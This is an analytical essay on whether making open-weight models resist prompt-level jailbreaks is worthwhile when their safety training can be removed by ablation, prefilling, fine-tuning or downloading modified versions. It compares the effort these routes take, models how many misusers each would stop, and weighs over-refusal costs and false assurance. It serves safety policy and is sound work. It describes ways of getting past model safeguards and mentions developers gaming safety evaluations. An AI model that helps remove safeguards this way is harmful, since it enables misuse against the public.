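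Many sources support the premise that safety training is easily removed from open-weight models. Volkov wrote in 2024 that "releasing model weights compromises safety". *Illusory Safety* (2025), published by FAR.AI, calls the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1 "illusory and easily removed". Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that defending against fine-tuning is strictly harder than defending against jailbreaks, so attacks on the weights will probably be the last to be stopped. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that removing guardrails takes so little computing power that it falls below any threshold for a "significant modification".

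Prompt-level work is wasted only if everyone who would use a prompt-level attack would also take the next easiest route when that attack fails. The two premises do not establish this, because they only describe what people can do.

Supporters of prompt-level robustness reply that people differ in how much effort they will make. Tse and colleagues agree with the UK AI Security Institute that even removable filters "deter unsophisticated actors". Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try prefilling and ablation before fine-tuning because they take less work. Struppek and colleagues see an "urgent need" for defences against prefilling, but they also found that ablated models did about as well as prefilled ones, so a person whose prefill failed might switch to ablation.

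The better argument for calling prompt-level robustness pointless is that making one attack harder achieves nothing if another takes little effort. The argument cannot rest on the fact that determined people get through, because that would rule out every safeguard on an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues say that even defences built to protect the weights can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

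### A thousand would-be misusers

In this invented example, 1,000 people are running an open-weight model and would misuse it if they could do so easily. Of these, 500 give up after ten minutes, another 300 after an hour, and 200 persist as long as it takes. A prompt-level attack takes five minutes, so all 1,000 succeed.

The developer then makes the model fully resistant to prompt-level attacks. The result depends on how long the next easiest route takes.

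| Next easiest route | People still willing | People stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made modified model, 8 minutes | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ready-made modified model, 30 minutes | 500 | 500 |
| Ablating the model oneself, 90 minutes | 200 | 800 |

More generally, let N(t) be the number of people who would spend at least t minutes. The prompt-level attack takes p minutes before the developer's work and p′ minutes after it, and the next easiest route takes w minutes. People choose whichever is quicker, so the work stops

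N(p) − N(min(p′, w))

people. However large p′ becomes, this can never exceed N(p) − N(w). The next easiest route therefore caps the benefit. If w is already smaller than p, people are not using the prompt-level attack in the first place, and the benefit is zero.

The cap also applies to efforts to remove modified models from the internet. Suppose getting a modified model takes 30 minutes and ablation takes 90. Taking down every modified model stops nobody if people can still use the prompt-level attack, which takes five minutes. Closing only the prompt-level attack stops 500 people, and doing both stops 800. Prompt-level robustness is therefore more useful when modified models are harder to get. 10a Labs' finding that growth in applications followed ease of installation suggests that differences in effort affect behaviour.

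Imperfect robustness can still have some effect. Suppose each prefill attempt takes two minutes and a developer cuts the success rate to 10 percent. Someone who gives up after ten minutes gets five attempts. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. About 295 of the 500 impatient people would fail, compared with all 500 if the attack never worked.

### What the example leaves out

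In the eight-minute case, closing the prompt-level attack stops nobody if everyone goes straight to the modified model, but it can stop people who try a prompt first. Someone who spends five of their ten minutes on a prompt that fails no longer has the eight minutes they need to use the modified model. If all 500 impatient people did this, closing the prompt-level attack would stop all of them. People who have never heard of modified models would also need time to find out about them.

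Repeated use makes a modified model worth the one-off effort of getting it, so prompt-level robustness is more likely to stop someone with a single question than someone running a fraud business.

Resistance to prefills can also hinder people who edit the weights. Against some small models protected with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues got their strongest results only by combining prefills with weight edits. But most current models have no such protection, and ablation alone usually works well enough.

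The result depends most on the split between 500, 300 and 200 people, and that split has the least evidence behind it. The example can therefore show which facts would settle the dispute, but not how large the benefit is.

### The cap in test results

Brugere and colleagues measured something close to the cap when they tested four weight edits and a prefill. They reported the average harm over all five attacks, which they call breadth, and the harm from the most effective attack, which they call exposure. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for Qwen2.5 7B, calculated from their results for each attack.

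| Defence | Prefill | Average of five attacks | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| LAT | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| INSEP | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Each side of the dispute can cite LAT as evidence. It would stop nearly everyone whose only method was this prefill, but it would not stop anyone willing to run Heretic, the best attack on that model. ART has the same average as LAT, but it limits a determined attacker more and a casual one less.

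None of the five attacks was fine-tuning, so the true exposure of all these models is probably higher than the last column suggests.

### People stopped and harm averted

Stopping half of all would-be misusers does not necessarily prevent half of the harm. If group i has nᵢ people who cause an average harm of hᵢ per person, stopping that group prevents nᵢ × hᵢ of harm. The table gives two invented examples of how the harm could be divided among the 1,000 people.

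| Group | People | Share of harm if all are equally harmful | Share if persistent people do most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up after ten minutes | 500 | 50% | 2% |
| Give up after an hour | 300 | 30% | 8% |
| Persist | 200 | 20% | 90% |

When it takes 30 minutes to get a modified model, blocking the prompt-level attack stops the 500 people in the top row. This prevents half of the harm in one case and 2 percent in the other.

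Which column is more realistic depends on the kind of harm. A person can write a threatening message or a phishing email with one answer from a model and a few minutes' work. Many people who do such things may be acting on impulse, so a half-hour obstacle could prevent a good deal of harm. Building a weapon or breaking into a company's network takes much longer, and someone unwilling to spend 30 minutes getting a model to help is unlikely to finish. Bengio and colleagues likewise reserve their concern for "highly motivated malicious actors".

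The risk of a catastrophe depends on the chance that at least one person succeeds. Suppose each of the 200 persistent people has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If each of the 500 impatient people has a 1 in a million chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only about 0.05 percent, so stopping them makes almost no difference. The impatient group would need about 200,000 people to pose the same risk as the 200 persistent ones. A popular open-weight model may have that many casual users, but probably few of them want to cause mass harm.

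If the risk of catastrophe is a few percent a year, several years could easily pass without one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of a catastrophe so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

Prompt-level robustness may deter the fewest downloaders of the models that could do the most damage. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed. They also expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models are so hard to run. A group that can set up the hardware for such a model is unlikely to give up after a few failed prompts.

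### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk something adds beyond what people could already do. Tse and colleagues apply the idea to open-weight models, citing *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024). If a new model provides only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, releasing it adds very little risk. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline.

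A safeguard's value is likewise the harm people do without it minus the harm they do by other means once it is in place. The cap is an example where the other means work just as well but take longer.

Attackers' other options may also be less useful to them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* assumes that attackers can use a weaker open-weight model without guardrails alongside a stronger closed model with safety training. An attacker might similarly choose between a new open-weight model that still refuses and an older one whose safety training somebody has removed. Suppose the new model would enable 10 percent of the 1,000 people to do harm and the older one 4 percent. If blocking the prompt-level attack makes all 1,000 switch to the older model, the number who do harm falls from 100 to 40, even though nobody gives up.

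This benefit lasts only until somebody publishes a modified version of the new model, which took days for GLM-5.3. The alternative is then the same model without its refusals, so the benefit again depends only on the extra effort involved.

The baseline also rises over time. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model for hacking trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. So a person who fails to get help from a closed model loses less by switching to an open one than they would have a year earlier.

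Marginal reasoning can mislead when every developer uses it separately. Suppose five developers have released equally capable models, all of which can be defeated with a five-minute prompt. If one developer fixes its model, people switch to another and nobody gives up. Each of the other four can truthfully say that fixing its own model would make no difference. But if all five fixed their models, and the next easiest route took 30 minutes, 500 of the 1,000 people would stop. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk from releases can add up even when each release looks acceptable.

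### Downloaded models

Someone who already runs a small model at home can often get a modified version quickly. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model is about 4 gigabytes and downloads in just over five minutes on a 100-megabit connection. The 16-gigabyte version takes about 21 minutes. With a few more minutes to find the file, the total falls between the eight-minute and 30-minute cases in the example. Blocking the prompt-level attack might stop many impatient people or almost none, depending on their connection and whether they know what to search for.

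The argument for prompt-level robustness is weaker still for people who have not yet downloaded a model. If a version with the safety training removed exists, it takes about as long to download as the original and does not need a prompt-level attack afterwards. Making the original more robust does not change which version these people would choose.

A very large model takes longer to replace. At 100 megabits per second, a 217-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3 would take nearly five hours to download, although anyone with the hardware to run it probably has a faster connection. They have also already spent far more than ten minutes on the project. The longer download raises the cap in theory, but it may deter few people.

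### Hosted open-weight models

People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company usually cannot change its weights. If their prompts fail, they have to leave the service and either set up a model on their own machine or find a company that sells access to a modified one.

This is a larger step for someone using a free app on a phone than for someone who already runs models at home and only has to download another file. The phone can probably run only a small model, which may give worse answers. A paid service such as Abliteration.ai avoids that problem, but it costs $20 a month after the free trial and may leave a payment record. Some people who would type a cover story into an app would not take either option, so w is larger for app users and the cap is higher.

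The company running the model can provide some of the protection by blocking prefills and filtering answers, but not every company does. Robustness trained into the weights is present on every host that runs the original model, including careless ones. It is also more useful against a cover story, which gets past a block on prefills because it looks like an ordinary message.

Robustness to attacks doesn't help with requests that a model already accepts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits as an agent, so a customer who wanted that help would not have needed an attack. A developer has to make sure that the model refuses the right requests before making its refusals harder to defeat.

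### What it costs

A developer can make a model more resistant by making it refuse more often, but it then also refuses more harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues tested this with harmless questions from two collections designed to reveal excessive refusals, such as how to write a controversial headline for a blog. The original Qwen2.5 7B refused about 5 percent of these questions, compared with 6 percent with INSEP and 8 percent with LAT. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers, which would rank that model as the safest on harm score alone, but it also made the model refuse 86 percent of the harmless questions.

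The harm to everyday use is much smaller than these percentages suggest, because most harmless requests do not look suspicious. INSEP added 1.3 percentage points to the refusal rate, so if one in 100 ordinary requests resembled the test questions, it would cause 13 extra refusals in every 100,000 requests. The loss from LAT on the 1-billion-parameter model would be much harder to justify.

Excessive refusals could also help misusers indirectly. People with lawful reasons to dislike refusals can create and share modified models too. Stokel-Walker reports that Weidmann, who developed Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". If a more cautious model led more of these people to share modified versions, those versions would become easier to find, and w would fall. How often this happens is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to prefer training that makes refusals harder to defeat over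 training that makes them more common.

The effort required of the developer varies a good deal. Recovery training for prefills can take little data, since Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful requests to make a large difference to Llama 2. Finding a method that works on a new model without damaging it takes more work. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of five defences to look for better settings. For most of the defences, the search raised a combined safety and usefulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.32. A developer that used a method's published settings without testing them could easily get a poor result. Staff who work on this have less time to filter training data or test what the model can do without its refusals.

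False assurance may be the largest drawback. If a developer reports that its model refuses nearly every harmful request, readers may conclude that the released weights are safe. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) cites Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5, which listed low rates of compliance with requests about crime and fraud. As far as the toolkit's developers know, Alibaba ran those tests without trying to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of standard tests for tampering may encourage developers to "game evaluations with superficial safeguards". They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release.

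People can rely too heavily even on defences designed to survive changes to the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* agrees that these defences might raise an attacker's costs but cautions against "over-reliance" on them in their current state. There is even less reason to rely on a defence designed only to stop prompt-level attacks.

The danger is greatest when a developer is deciding whether to release a model at all. If good results against prompt-level attacks persuaded it to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, the harm from people who remove the refusals could easily outweigh the benefit of deterring people who give up when their prompts fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment must consider malicious fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path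 to Open Weights* lists "What happens if guardrails are removed?" among the questions the company asks before a release.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for GLM-5.3's developer, recommend full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as the original. Under that rule, prompt-level robustness cannot make an otherwise unsafe release acceptable. A developer whose model meets the standard can still add prompt-level robustness to hinder people who would try a prompt-level attack but wouldn't modify the model.
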